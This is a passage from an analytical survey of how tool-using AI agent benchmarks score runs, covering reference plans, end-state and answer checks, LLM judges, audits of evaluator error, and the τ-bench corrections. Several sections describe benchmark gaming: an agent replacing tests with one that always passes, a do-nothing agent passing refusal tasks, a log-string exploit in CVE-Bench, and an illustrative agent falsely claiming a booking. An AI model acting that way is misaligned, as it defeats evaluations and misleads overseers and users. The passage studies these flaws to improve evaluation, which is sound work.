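The best reason for keeping a reference plan is that it can show where a run went wrong. In GTA's step-by-step mode, the model receives the first n steps of the reference plan and has to produce step n + 1 without running any tools, so an earlier mistake cannot affect a later step. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o picked the right tool more often than GPT-4 did (70% of steps against 61%) but got the arguments right slightly less often (35% against 38%). It also gave fewer correct final answers when it ran the tools itself (42% against 47%). A tester who saw only the final-answer scores would not know that the weaker model was better at choosing tools. Across the 16 models in the study, accuracy on arguments correlated with final-answer accuracy more closely than the other step-by-step measures did, and Wang and colleagues concluded that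 arguments were the main weakness.

This kind of test can overstate a model's ability, though, because the model always starts from a correct history and never has to work from its own errors. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models both for complete plans and for the next few steps of a task already under way. GPT-4o was right in 58% of cases when continuing a task, but only 20% of its complete plans were correct. For GPT-5 the figures were 77% and 75%. The two sets of tasks differ, but complete plans were also harder in a comparison of 300 matched cases.

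GTA's results hint that its reference plan is sometimes too strict. GPT-4's arguments were marked correct in 38% of steps, but it answered 47% of the questions correctly, even though nearly every question takes at least two steps. Part of the difference is because GPT-4 could retry after an error when it ran the tools. But some of the arguments marked wrong would probably have worked.

The main objection to reference plans is that the stored plan is one solution, and the agent may have found another. Kamiński and colleagues add that an agent cannot work out a fixed list of tools from the request alone. In their view, with such lists, tools that a solution happened to use become requirements.

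In DynamicMCPBench, 15.5% of the 4,651 requirements to use a tool accept more than one tool. Each task has about 2.5 tool requirements on average, so if the flexible ones were spread evenly, about a third of tasks would have at least one. The true share could be higher, because a language model listed the alternatives and may have missed some.

The other measurement comes from *m&m's*, whose developers collected substitutes for each tool, checked them by hand, and combined them into alternative plans. Accepting these plans raised the models' accuracy by less than five percentage points, and GPT-4's by about two. So the penalty seems small for short tasks whose requests already suggest the steps. However, the substitutes replace tools in given positions, so a plan with one step fewer would still fail. A strong model can add three days to a date without a tool, so it has less use for adjust_date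 than a weak one. The penalty may therefore be largest for the better models, which would be a flaw in a test meant to rank them.

One remedy is to store several plans. AuditKIT's evaluator accepts a list of valid plans and scores the agent against the one that fits best. *AuditKIT* acknowledges that this makes the score somewhat optimistic, because the evaluator chooses the plan after the run. Someone also has to think of all the valid plans in advance.

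Another is to combine the plan with a check on the end state. The developers of *EnvFactory* (2026), a system for training agents, reward a run according to

R = α · R_traj + (1 − α) · R_state − γ · P_length

where R_traj measures how well the calls match the reference, R_state compares the end states, and P_length penalises unnecessarily long runs. The weights α and γ set the balance. The end state alone would not be enough, because it cannot tell a perfect flight search from a hopeless one. The reference calls alone would not be enough either, since independent searches can come in any order and a setting such as the maximum number of results may vary harmlessly. But a weighted sum still takes something away from a valid alternative.

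*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which has 555 tasks in simulated business software, uses reference solutions only to prove that its tasks are solvable. Before a task enters the benchmark, its reference solution must reach the required end state from a fresh environment. The agents under test are then free to solve the task differently. A benchmark like this could have careful, human-written plans and never compare an agent with them, so a tick for human-annotated planning would not show how it scores agents.

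### Plan quality and task success

Matching a reference plan is a useful stand-in for success if runs that match usually succeed. *TRAJECT-Bench*, which has 5,670 requests and 1,228 tools, reports both matching and success, so it can be used to test this. A language model wrote the plans whose calls don't depend on each other. For chains, in which one call needs the result of another, people designed the tool sequence and a model filled in the details. People inspected both kinds of plan. The developers also removed tools that duplicated others, so that each task would have one right tool. This makes exact matching fairer than it would be in a real catalogue with five flight-search tools.

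These are some of the results in *TRAJECT-Bench*. "Simple" requests spell out what the user wants, and "hard" ones only imply it:

| Model and tasks | Tools exactly as in the plan | Correct final answer |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Claude-4, simple | 84.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude-4, hard | 44.5% | 51.7% |
| GPT5-mini, hard | 15.5% | 38.0% |
| o4-mini, chains | 78.9% | 76.1% |

Models that match the plan more often tend to answer correctly more often. Across all ten models tested, the correlation between the two columns is 0.97 for simple requests and 0.85 for hard ones. The choice between the two measures therefore makes little difference when ranking models, at least on simple requests.

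On individual tasks, a correct answer doesn't always go with a match to the reference plan. GPT5-mini answered 38% of the hard requests correctly and used exactly the reference tools in 15.5%, so in at least 22.5% of cases it was right without matching the plan. It may have found another route, made an unnecessary call, or already known the answer. The LLM judge that marked the answers may also have been lenient. In the chains, o4-mini matched the plan more often than it answered correctly, so it must sometimes have called the right tools and still failed. The exact-match score ignores arguments, and one wrong value in a chain makes every later step wrong.

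Each hard request is a vaguer version of a simple request with the same reference plan, and Claude-4's rate of exact matches was 47% lower on the hard requests. Claude-4 may have misunderstood the vaguer wording, or the wording may have allowed more solutions, making the reference plan an unfair standard. The other scores favour the first explanation. Correct answers fell by 43%, and so did the marks from an LLM judge that rated whether the calls could satisfy the request and is meant for cases without a reference plan. These scores should have fallen less if Claude-4 had mostly been finding good alternatives.

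None of this shows that a better plan causes success, since a stronger model will both plan and execute better. Sun and colleagues varied the plan itself. On 400 tasks from ToolSandbox and tau2-bench, three models either started work immediately, wrote a plan first, or revised their plan with guidance from the benchmark's criteria. The revised plans were more often correct, and execution scores rose for all three models. But revising a plan also involves thinking more about the task, so better plans may not explain all of the improvement.

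*From Plan to Action* (2026) examines agents that repair software, where plans are instructions given to the agent rather than stored solutions. Agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan, though removing a step helped in individual cases. When the plan no longer told agents to reproduce the fault first, some fixed faults they had failed to fix before, mainly because they had been writing poor tests for that step.

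The most direct attempt to isolate planning is by Cao and Liu (2026), in *PSE*. They split each move of an agent into three decisions and gave each decision to a separate model:

- **Planning** decides whether to search for more tools, execute one, or finish.
- **Selection** picks a tool from those found so far.
- **Execution** writes the arguments.

Claude Opus 5.5 made all three decisions on 600 simulated office tasks in areas such as sales and finance. Cao and Liu then handed one decision at a time to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5. A run passed if the end state met every condition of the task.

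| Decision handed to the weaker model | Success with Haiku | Success with Sonnet |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| None (Opus makes all three) | 33% | 33% |
| Planning | 19% | 28% |
| Selection | 26% | 32% |
| Execution | 23% | 30% |

The paper's text gives different figures for Haiku, with a fall from 29% to 15% for planning, but the order is the same. Each task ran only once, so each rate has a standard error of nearly two percentage points. The 14-point loss from weaker planning is far too large to be chance, though the gap between selection and execution might be due to chance.

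In this study, planning means only choosing which of three kinds of move to make next. The planning model never writes out a sequence of calls like the ones in GTA or T1. An agent that picks the wrong tool may see an error and try again, but it can't undo a decision to finish, even if it made that decision too early. This difference may explain some of planning's importance, but the overall success rates cannot show how much.

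Cao and Liu also gave undivided agents an Opus-written description of the usual workflows in each area and a list of the tools that the area's tasks require. Success rose from 33% to 55% for Opus and from 14% to 38% for Haiku, so the weaker model with this help did better than the stronger one without it. Cao and Liu take this as a sign that agents plan badly partly because they don't know how the work is normally done. The tool list may also have contributed, since the agents no longer had to search for tools and saw no irrelevant ones. The experiment measured the effect of planning without comparing any run to a reference plan, because success depended on the end state.

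## What execution checks compare

Every row of T1's table has a tick for "execution result evaluation". But evaluators can look at several different things, from the text of a call to the message that the user finally reads:

| Check | A run passes if | What the benchmark must store |
|---|---|---|
| Written form | the calls match the reference calls | The reference calls |
| Error-free run | no call causes an error | Nothing |
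| Output | the tools returned the same results as for the reference plan | The reference results |
| End state | the environment ends up as it should | Its expected contents |
| Final answer | a short answer equals the right one | The answer |
| Required facts | the answer contains enough of the facts on a list | The list |
| Judge's verdict | an LLM judge approves of the run | Grading criteria |

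A check on how a tool call is written works even if the tool doesn't exist, so it is not an execution check. Any of the other six could justify a tick for execution checks, although they test very different things.

### The written form of a call

To score a model on APIBench, Patil and colleagues turn its code into a syntax tree, which represents the structure of the code with the function at the root and the arguments as branches. They then look for a matching entry in their dataset. One of their examples loads an image classifier:

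```
torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision:v0.10.0', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)
```

The match must include the function, the collection (pytorch/vision) and the name of the classifier (densenet121). It ignores `pretrained=True` because that argument is optional. Spacing and punctuation make no difference, though they would in a comparison of the raw text. A call that matches nothing in the dataset counts as a hallucination, meaning that the model invented a tool, while a call to the wrong existing tool counts as an ordinary error.

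In this PyTorch call, the optional argument `pretrained` determines whether the classifier has trained or random weights, and the default is random. Because the argument is optional, a model that omits it passes, even though its classifier would be useless.

The test was even weaker for Hugging Face, which supplies more than half of APIBench's tools. The dataset contains only a small part of Hugging Face's collection, so a model could name a suitable tool that wasn't in the dataset. Patil and colleagues therefore checked only whether each model named the right category of tool, except for Gorilla, the model they had trained.

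T1's tick for APIBench is a mistake. Wang and colleagues describe APIBench's metrics as focused on syntax-tree accuracy, and the original paper, by Patil and colleagues, confirms this. Patil and colleagues ran code only to test their metric. Of 100 Gorilla outputs, tree matching accepted 78, human reviewers also judged 78 correct, and 72 ran. The difference came from supporting code, such as commands that install software, and from other problems outside the call itself. They considered it impractical to run everything, since each tool needs its own software libraries and sometimes expensive hardware. None of the scores they report for competing models depends on running a call. They do write that tree matching checks "functional correctness", which may explain the tick.

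Two of APIBench's four authors later helped build the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which uses syntax trees for many of its single-turn tasks. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) point out that the method scales easily to thousands of functions. Nobody has to keep those functions working, which is an advantage given what happened to ToolBench.

### Whether the calls ran and what they returned

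The tick for m&m's is easier to defend. Besides scoring tool and argument names, m&m's reports a pass rate, which is the share of a model's plans that run without an error. Measuring this requires running the tools, which justifies the word "execution" in the column heading. But the pass rate hardly justifies the word "result", because a plan that searches for hotels in San Juan instead of San Jose also runs without an error.

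An error-free run rules out some common faults, such as a missing argument or a value that the code uses before creating it. T1's evaluator checks whether the agent's code runs without error, and also compares the search results it saves with those that the reference code saves. On conversations about hotels and restaurants, Chakraborty and colleagues found that code from Llama 3.3 70B ran without error 99.6% of the time, but its saved results matched the reference only 38.4% of the time.

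For conversations about attractions, the order was reversed. The same model's code ran 63.7% of the time, but its saved results matched 78.6% of the time, probably because some turns require the agent to save nothing new. If the code crashes on such a turn, the saved results stay as they were, so a comparison of outputs counts the turn as correct even though the code failed.

T1's invented flights and hotels never change, so the stored results stay valid, and T1 fully meets the criterion in the heading above its tick.

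### The end state

*WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office with five databases, which cover the calendar, emails, website visits, customers and projects. The agent has 26 tools and receives requests such as cancelling the next meeting with a colleague. After it finishes, the evaluator compares all five databases with their expected contents. The 690 tasks come from 69 handwritten templates, each with a function that computes those expected contents.

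The agent can reach that state through any sequence of calls. In one example, it has to create a task on a project board named "Front end" but writes "Front End". The tool returns a message that no such board exists, and the agent corrects the name and creates the task. WorkBench passes this run, although an evaluator that required exactly the reference calls would fail it because of the extra call.

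This freedom requires each task to have exactly one right end state, so the user has to specify things that people normally leave to an assistant. In one task, the agent must email a colleague if website traffic has been stable, and the user dictates the email word for word. If the user asked only for something friendly, too many different emails would be correct for a comparison of databases to work.

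Comparing entire databases also reveals damage done by the agent. Styles and colleagues count a side effect whenever an agent changes the databases in a way that does not match the expected outcome. With all tools available, GPT-4 failed 77% of the tasks about customer records, but only 6% of those tasks ended with a side effect. It failed fewer of the website analytics tasks (61%), but 54% of them ended with a side effect. An employer might well accept more failures if they were harmless, but success rates alone don't show which failures cause damage.

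About 18% of WorkBench's tasks require no change to the databases, for example a request to cancel the meetings on a day that has none. An agent that did nothing would leave the databases correct on these tasks. Yet GPT-3.5 scored 0% when given all 26 tools, because the tool descriptions did not fit into its input. The evaluator must therefore also fail runs that break down, even if the databases are correct.

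The most important limit is that a database doesn't record what the agent told the user. If someone asks when their next meeting is, a right answer and a wrong one leave the calendar in the same state.

### Answers, facts and judges

GAIA, by contrast, checks only the agent's answer. Styles and colleagues note that each question has a unique answer. The answers are short, such as a number or a few words, so a program can compare them with the stored ones. The check is easy to run and leaves the choice of tools to the agent. But it doesn't show whether the agent used any tools, so a remembered answer or a lucky guess passes. GAIA's tick is correct only if the agent's answer counts as the result of its execution.

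GTA's answers are sometimes longer, and for questions with a definite answer Wang and colleagues store two lists of phrases. The agent's answer must contain every phrase on one list and none on the other. For 16 open-ended questions, a program measures how similar the answer is to three answers that people wrote. Another 57 tasks ask for an image. For these, the evaluator checks the arguments of the tool call rather than the image, on the grounds that the right arguments should produce a suitable image. GTA's tick is therefore right for 172 of its 229 tasks, while the other 57 get something closer to a check on written form.

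Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, use a list of facts. For each of the benchmark's 1,000 tasks, experts prepared a list of claims that a correct answer should contain, 4.7 on average. An LLM judge receives one claim at a time together with the agent's final answer. It gives 1 if the answer fully covers the claim, 0.5 if it covers part of it, and 0 otherwise. For a task with n claims and marks c₁ to cₙ, the score is the average:

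coverage = (c₁ + … + cₙ) / n

The agent passes if its coverage is at least 0.75. Bandi and colleagues also store a reference plan for each task, but they use it only to confirm that the task is solvable and to diagnose failures.

One task asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising controls, and for the start date and locality of the company's campaign with the highest engagement rate. The company's records contain three campaigns that tie for first place. The five claims cover the paper's title, its abstract, the tie, the three dates and the three localities. An agent that finds only one of the campaigns gets full marks for the title and abstract, nothing for the tie, and perhaps half marks for the dates and localities. It then scores 3/5 = 0.6 and fails. An agent that finds all three campaigns but gets every locality wrong scores 4/5 = 0.8 and passes.

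More generally, an agent can get one claim completely wrong and still pass if the task has at least four claims, since (n − 1)/n is then at least 0.75. The judge is also instructed to normally accept any number within 5% of the correct value. Because the judge sees only the claim and the answer, false statements that no claim covers don't lower the score. GTA's list of forbidden phrases could catch some of these, but only the ones its makers anticipated.

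Other benchmarks, including MCP-Bench and LiveMCPBench (95 tasks on live servers), use an LLM to judge the whole run. Bandi and colleagues object that such a judge may score a wordy answer differently from a short one with the same content. Their own method also uses a judge but gives it narrower questions, which should reduce the influence of style. However, these questions take a long time to prepare. Each task took 4.6 hours of expert work on average, or about 4,600 hours in total, though this includes writing the request and testing the solution. Judging the whole run takes far less preparation and can cover things that nobody listed in advance, such as whether an itinerary is sensible.

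ToolBench's tick in T1's table is also based on a judge's verdict, since ChatGPT graded its runs. TravelPlanner's evaluator checks the finished itinerary against the budget and other constraints, much like checking it against a list of required facts. The column's nine ticks cover nearly every kind of check in the table at the start of this section, including the kind that doesn't execute anything.

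### One hotel booking under all seven checks

To see the differences on a single run, suppose we add a `book_hotel` tool to the San Jose trip, since T1's tools can't book anything. The traveller asks the agent to find a flight, book the cheapest hotel with a pool and say what the stay will cost. The right hotel costs $150 a night, or $450 for the three nights.

One agent makes all the right calls and books the right room, but multiplies the price by two nights instead of three and tells the traveller that the stay will cost $300. Another agent finds the same flight and hotel but never calls `book_hotel`. It still tells the traveller that the room is booked and will cost $450.

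| Check | Right booking, wrong price | No booking, right price |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Written form | Pass | Fail |
| Error-free run | Pass | Pass |
| Output | Pass | Fail |
| End state | Pass | Fail |
| Final answer (total price) | Fail | Pass |
| Required facts | Pass | Pass |
| Judge's verdict | Depends | Depends |

Only the final-answer check is certain to catch the wrong price, because the stored answer here is the price. If the benchmark had stored the hotel's name instead, the agent would have passed that check.

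The required facts in this example are the flight, the hotel, the two dates and the total price, scored as in MCP-Atlas. The first agent gets four out of five, which is enough to pass. It could have scored five if it had said $470, which is within 5% of $450. The second agent scores five out of five because its message is the same as one a successful agent would have written.

A judge that receives the tool outputs could detect both the price of $150 a night and the missing booking. The final messages alone give no reason to doubt either agent.

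In this example, an end-state check and a final-answer check each miss one agent, but together they catch both. Tau-Bench combines the two checks in roughly this way. The combination makes sense for any task in which the user wants both an action and information.

Most of these checks ignore wasted work. An agent that searched for hotels forty times before booking could leave the same end state and give the same answer as one that searched once. Only a strict comparison with the reference calls would be certain to penalise the extra searches. *MCP-Atlas* reports average times separately, and they vary widely between models with similar scores. GLM-5.1 passed 75.6% of tasks and averaged 149 seconds per task, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 79.1% and averaged 71 seconds. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) introduces TAE-Bench, which includes efficiency in its evaluation of 191 long tasks. People mapped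 the evidence an agent may legitimately need for each task, to distinguish useful calls from wasted ones.

### How BFCL's checks changed

A benchmark's checks can also change while its name stays the same. Over its four versions, BFCL has relied steadily less on checking the written form of the call.

The original version introduced the comparison of syntax trees, according to a short history by Salesforce. For single requests, the documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, also lists tests that run the model's call to see whether it works, and tests of whether the model avoids calling irrelevant functions. Version 2, from August 2024, added functions and requests that users had contributed, which made the tasks more realistic but did not change the basic scoring method.

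Version 3 followed in September 2024 and added multi-turn conversations, in which the evaluator checks the state of the simulated system after each turn. LLM Stats' *BFCL-v3* lists vehicle control, share trading, travel booking and file management among the subjects. It also describes a check on the agent's path, which covers calls that only look something up. Checking after every turn is stricter than checking once at the end, because an agent that makes a mistake in one turn fails even if it repairs the mistake in the next.

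In July 2025, Patil and colleagues announced version 4, which adds web search, memory and a test of how sensitive models are to the required format. The web-search tasks have short final answers, much like GAIA's. In one, the agent must name the richest billionaire, in April 2025, from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. It has to identify the tea and then the country before it can look up the person.

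According to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, web search and memory together count for 40% of the overall score in version 4, conversations with several turns for 30%, and the two groups of single-turn requests for 10% each. The last 10% is for recognising when no function is relevant. Syntax-tree checks, the main method in the original version, can therefore account for at most about a fifth of the score. One reason for the shift is that models got better at the simple tasks. By 2025, Patil, Mao and their co-authors found that the best models excelled at single-turn calls but still had trouble with memory and long tasks.

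A comparison table with one row for BFCL can describe only one version, and the correct entry for execution checks depends on which one. Scores also depend on the version. A model's score on version 1 mostly measured whether it could write a call correctly, so a lower score on version 4 wouldn't mean the model had become worse.

### Failures that happen after the calls

How much a check on the calls misses depends on where agents go wrong. Bandi and colleagues tested 20 models on MCP-Atlas and had a language model diagnose about 6,900 failed runs, using the reference plans as a guide. They classified 63.3% of the failures as cognitive and 36.7% as problems with tool calls:

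| Group | Main cause of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|:---:|
| Cognitive | Stopped too early | 18.7% |
| Cognitive | Misunderstood the task | 15.1% |
| Cognitive | Combined results wrongly | 12.0% |
| Cognitive | Misread a tool's response | 7.6% |
| Cognitive | Invented facts | 4.1% |
| Cognitive | Made a logical error | 4.1% |
| Cognitive | Ignored a constraint | 1.7% |
| Tool call | Used no tools | 10.5% |
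| Tool call | Did not recover from an error | 10.3% |
| Tool call | Chose the wrong tool | 9.0% |
| Tool call | Wrote a malformed call | 6.9% |

The boundary between the groups is debatable, so these figures don't establish that the calls were fine in 63.3% of the failures. An agent that stops too early has usually left out calls it needed, and a comparison with the reference plan would show that they were missing. Counting those failures as tool-call problems would raise that group's share to 55.4%, a majority. But using no tools at all could equally count as a failure to understand the task.

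A firmer figure is 27.8%, the share of failures from four causes that can occur even after a perfect set of calls: combining results wrongly, misreading a response, inventing facts and making a logical error. Checks on written form, errors or output could miss all of these failures, but a check on the answer might catch them.

This share was much larger for some of the newest models in the study, which dates from May 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped too early in 36.3% of its failures, and the four causes accounted for 18.6%. For its successor, Opus 4.7, stopping early fell to 3.8% and the four causes rose to 46.6%. Opus 4.7 failed somewhat less often overall, but the number of failures from the four causes still rose substantially. GPT-5.5's figures were similar to Opus 4.7's, at 3.6% and 38.2%. A benchmark that checked only the calls could have missed almost half of Opus 4.7's failures.

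## How often automatic checks are wrong

A tick for execution checks shows only that a benchmark has such a check. To measure how often the check is right, people have to read the runs and compare their verdicts with the evaluator's. In the main study of this kind on tool-use benchmarks, experts disagreed with the evaluator on 18.5% of runs.

An evaluator can be wrong in two directions. A false negative is a successful run that it fails, such as the San Jose run in which the agent worked out the check-out date without calling `adjust_date`. A false positive is an unsuccessful run that it passes, such as the one that booked the right hotel but gave the traveller a price $150 too low. In a benchmark's score the two partly cancel out:

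measured score = true score − (false negatives − false positives) / number of runs

A score can therefore be nearly right even if many individual verdicts are wrong.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines two conditions for a sound benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. A task that asks for the battery level of a machine without a battery lacks task validity, because even a capable agent cannot solve it, and the task has to be replaced. Outcome validity means that the evaluator passes a run if and only if the agent succeeded. An evaluator that rejects "$1,200" because the stored answer is "1200" lacks outcome validity and has to be improved.

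### The audit of July 2026

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, collected 496 runs from four benchmarks. Three experts read the requests, calls, tool outputs, state changes and final answers, judged whether the agent had succeeded in each run, and resolved disagreements among themselves. This took 89 hours of work, or about 11 minutes per run. If all three read every run, each spent less than four minutes per run on average, which is little time for a long run.

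| Benchmark | Basis of the verdict | Agent model | Runs | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| τ²-bench retail | Database comparison and checks on messages | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge with a list of facts | MiniMax M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Syntax trees and simulator state | MiniMax M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge of the whole run | MiniMax M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

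In τ²-bench retail, eight of the errors were false negatives and three were false positives. The official score was therefore too low by (8 − 3)/112, or about 4.5 percentage points, less than half the error rate.

One false negative comes from a check on the agent's message. A customer cancels two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of the others. Two remain, at $402 and $306, so the agent answers $708. It made all five expected calls and left the database in the right state, but the run fails because the final message doesn't contain the text "1628". That total includes reservations that the customer had asked to cancel. (The paper presents this as a retail case, although it concerns flights, so it may not be one of the eight.)

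In one false positive, a customer asks to return two orders, and the agent transfers the customer to a human without returning anything. The expected database is the same as the starting one, so the run passes.

BFCL's errors often come from comparing details that don't matter to the request. Vaghasiya and colleagues examined 50 of its conversations, of which BFCL had failed 25. In 20 of those 25, the simulated system was not in the expected state. Some of the agents had left out a required action. Others had done what the user wanted but failed because a punctuation mark or an unrelated field was different, or because the evaluator ended the run before the agent could correct a mistake. The paper doesn't give the number of each kind of failure.

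The LLM judges made other mistakes, such as accepting that an agent had finished a task when the tool outputs did not support it. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and He, 2025) has a suite of 70 servers with 527 tools. Its default scoring program calls a language model twice for each task, first to list the key points that a solution must cover, and then to compare the run with that list. The program uses the human-written solution steps only if the first call fails. Because the list is new each time, the same run may be scored against a strict list in one evaluation and a lenient one in the next.

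To see how much scores vary, Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the whole benchmark 23 times with the same agent and settings. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The standard deviation is more useful than the range, which grows with the number of runs. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 5.4, or about 7.6 points, so if two models had one run each, a ten-point lead could easily be due to chance.

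These figures don't isolate the judge, because the agent also behaved differently from run to run. There may have been a third cause. If the result of each task varied independently, the standard deviation could be at most

√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) = 4.7 points

and tasks that the agent always passes or always fails would make it smaller. The observed 5.4 points is surprisingly high by comparison, though 23 runs are too few to be sure. Perhaps some runs went badly for a reason that affected many tasks at once, such as a server that was down.

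The audit tested each benchmark with only one agent model, which is its main weakness. An agent that solves tasks in unusual ways will get more false negatives than one that solves them as expected, so using other agents could have changed the error rates and perhaps the order of the four benchmarks.

Vaghasiya and colleagues also propose their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, so they have an interest in finding fault with the others. In Tool-Veritas, programs first check the state of the environment. An LLM judge then rates qualities such as clear communication, but it cannot overturn a failed check. Experts agreed with 401 of its 420 verdicts, or 95.5%. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a controlled comparison, because the tasks and models differ from those in the audit.

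Even at 95.5% agreement, errors can distort a comparison between models. All 19 errors were false negatives. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had none of them, and GPT-4o mini had six. Sonnet therefore solved 66 of the 70 tasks according to both the benchmark and the experts, while GPT-4o mini solved 58 according to the benchmark and 64 according to the experts.

Errors seem about as common in benchmarks for agents that operate websites and desktop programs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs scored as failures on five such benchmarks. It found 16 false negatives and seven broken tasks, so 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. It covered only runs scored as failures, so it could not find false positives.

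WebArena and WorkArena both use programs to check results, but WebArena's checks wrongly failed five of 23 runs and WorkArena's wrongly failed none of 24. With so few runs, WorkArena's true rate of wrongly failed runs could still be around 10%. Still, the difference suggests that accuracy depends on how carefully each check is written as well as on the kind of check.

### Passing without doing anything

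Zhu and colleagues turned their two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, published in July 2025, and used it to assess ten popular benchmarks, including GAIA and τ-bench. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. None met every criterion for reporting results, and eight had weaknesses in design or implementation that their developers did not acknowledge.

The counts don't measure the size of the flaws, so the researchers also ran experiments. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without solving any tasks. Some flaws also made scores too low. In OSWorld, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, which lowered one leading agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

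In their best-known result, an agent that returns nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, while an agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35%. Some customers in these tasks ask for things that the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, as does returning nothing. The agent that returns nothing passed only 6% of the retail tasks.

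It makes sense to test whether agents refuse forbidden requests, and a weak agent may well grant them. So the GPT-4o agent's 35% doesn't mean that it had no ability. It may have solved many of the possible tasks and wrongly granted some of the impossible ones, but readers would need separate scores for the two groups to tell. Running an agent that does nothing also takes very little compute, and it gives readers a floor for comparing other scores. WorkBench would benefit from the same test because it also has tasks that require no change.

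The flaw is hard to assign to just one of the two conditions, and Zhu and colleagues cite it under both. An agent can solve the task without the ability the task should test, and the evaluator passes an agent that tells the customer nothing.

Their checklist also helped to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into web applications. One attack makes the database pause, and the evaluator checked for it by searching the database's log for the pause command. An agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even where it would never run. This flaw had inflated the success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

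### Correcting τ-bench

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 165 τ-bench tasks by hand and released a corrected version, τ-bench Verified. They estimated that errors had limited scores to roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks.

They list 24 corrections to the reference actions for the airline and 18 for the shop. In one retail task, the customer wanted to exchange an item for the cheapest version, and the reference exchanged it for the identical item, which the shop's rules forbid. In an airline task, the reference gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delay, although the rules allow this only if the customer changes or cancels the booking. Other references accepted only one of several good outcomes. For example, an agent passed if it booked a trip with no checked bags but failed if it included the three free bags the passenger was entitled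 to.

The instructions for the simulated customers were also too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks. One customer was supposed to pay with "the credit card" but had two on file, and the benchmark accepted only one of them.

Some of the corrections probably change no verdicts, so the number of corrections overstates how many tasks had been scored wrongly. For example, one retail reference now lets the agent cancel either of two orders first, but τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one, and the final database is the same either way.

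Three models took both versions of the benchmark, with these average scores over three runs:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 ranked last on the original airline tasks and first on the revised ones. With only 50 tasks, its lead over Claude could be chance, but its 20-point lead over Qwen is harder to explain that way, especially since Qwen led by four points in the original. Some of the improvement must come from clearer instructions, which made the tasks easier, so the table doesn't show the effect of scoring errors alone.

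People who audit benchmarks may also disagree about what counts as an error. The July 2026 audit counted the agent's pass as a false positive because it transferred a customer without returning two orders. In a similar retail task, Cuadron and colleagues removed a return from the reference because they read the rules to mean that the agent should transfer the customer without first doing anything irreversible. By that standard, an agent that only transfers the customer should pass.

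The HAL leaderboard at Princeton University removed the doubtful tasks instead of correcting them. Its *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists 24 of the 50 as having known faults. Thirteen agents average 44% on all 50 tasks, and thirteen average 62% on the 26 that HAL kept. If these are the same agents, they passed only about a quarter of the faulty tasks. Removing tasks is quick and avoids arguments over the right answer, but a score on 26 tasks is less precise, and some of the removed tasks may simply have been hard.

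Sierra, the company that maintains τ-bench, accepted many of the criticisms. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the new version includes fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, many of them from Amazon's audit and several from Anthropic. The fixes correct expected actions, remove ambiguities and tighten the criteria. Sierra doesn't mention in its announcement whether an agent that does nothing can still pass.

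The corrected tasks came out in March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, and the original repository is now marked as outdated. τ-bench dates from June 2024, so the fixes took 21 months to reach the official version. Cuadron and colleagues point out that τ²-bench had meanwhile inherited the faulty airline and retail tasks.

### One set of runs, three measures

A wrong measure can also reverse the result of an experiment. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, April 2026, later revised) scored the same runs in three ways. The agents used simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. The stored reference texts only described the tasks. One of them, "Weather analysis for Mumbai", contains no temperature for an answer to match.

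The first measure looks for matching text. It passes an answer that contains the beginning of the reference or one of the reference's longer opening words, so the word "weather" would be enough to pass the Mumbai task. The second is the majority verdict of three LLM judges that compare the answer with the reference. The third is a program, the validator, that works out what the tools should have returned, then checks the calls, the arguments used, any state changes and the values in the answer.

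| Measure | Accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash | Change in error rate after one wrong argument |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Matching text | 63.4% | −3.2 points |
| Three LLM judges | 29.4% | +2.5 points |
| Validator | 5.6% | +22.0 points |

The last column comes from 1,085 pairs of runs, each with the same model and task. In one run of each pair, Gurram replaced an argument of the first call with a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester for London. The validator's error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. With text matching, errors appeared to fall because an answer about the wrong city still shares words with the reference. The LLM judges marked most answers wrong in both runs, so their results changed little, and a researcher relying on them would have concluded that a wrong argument hardly matters.

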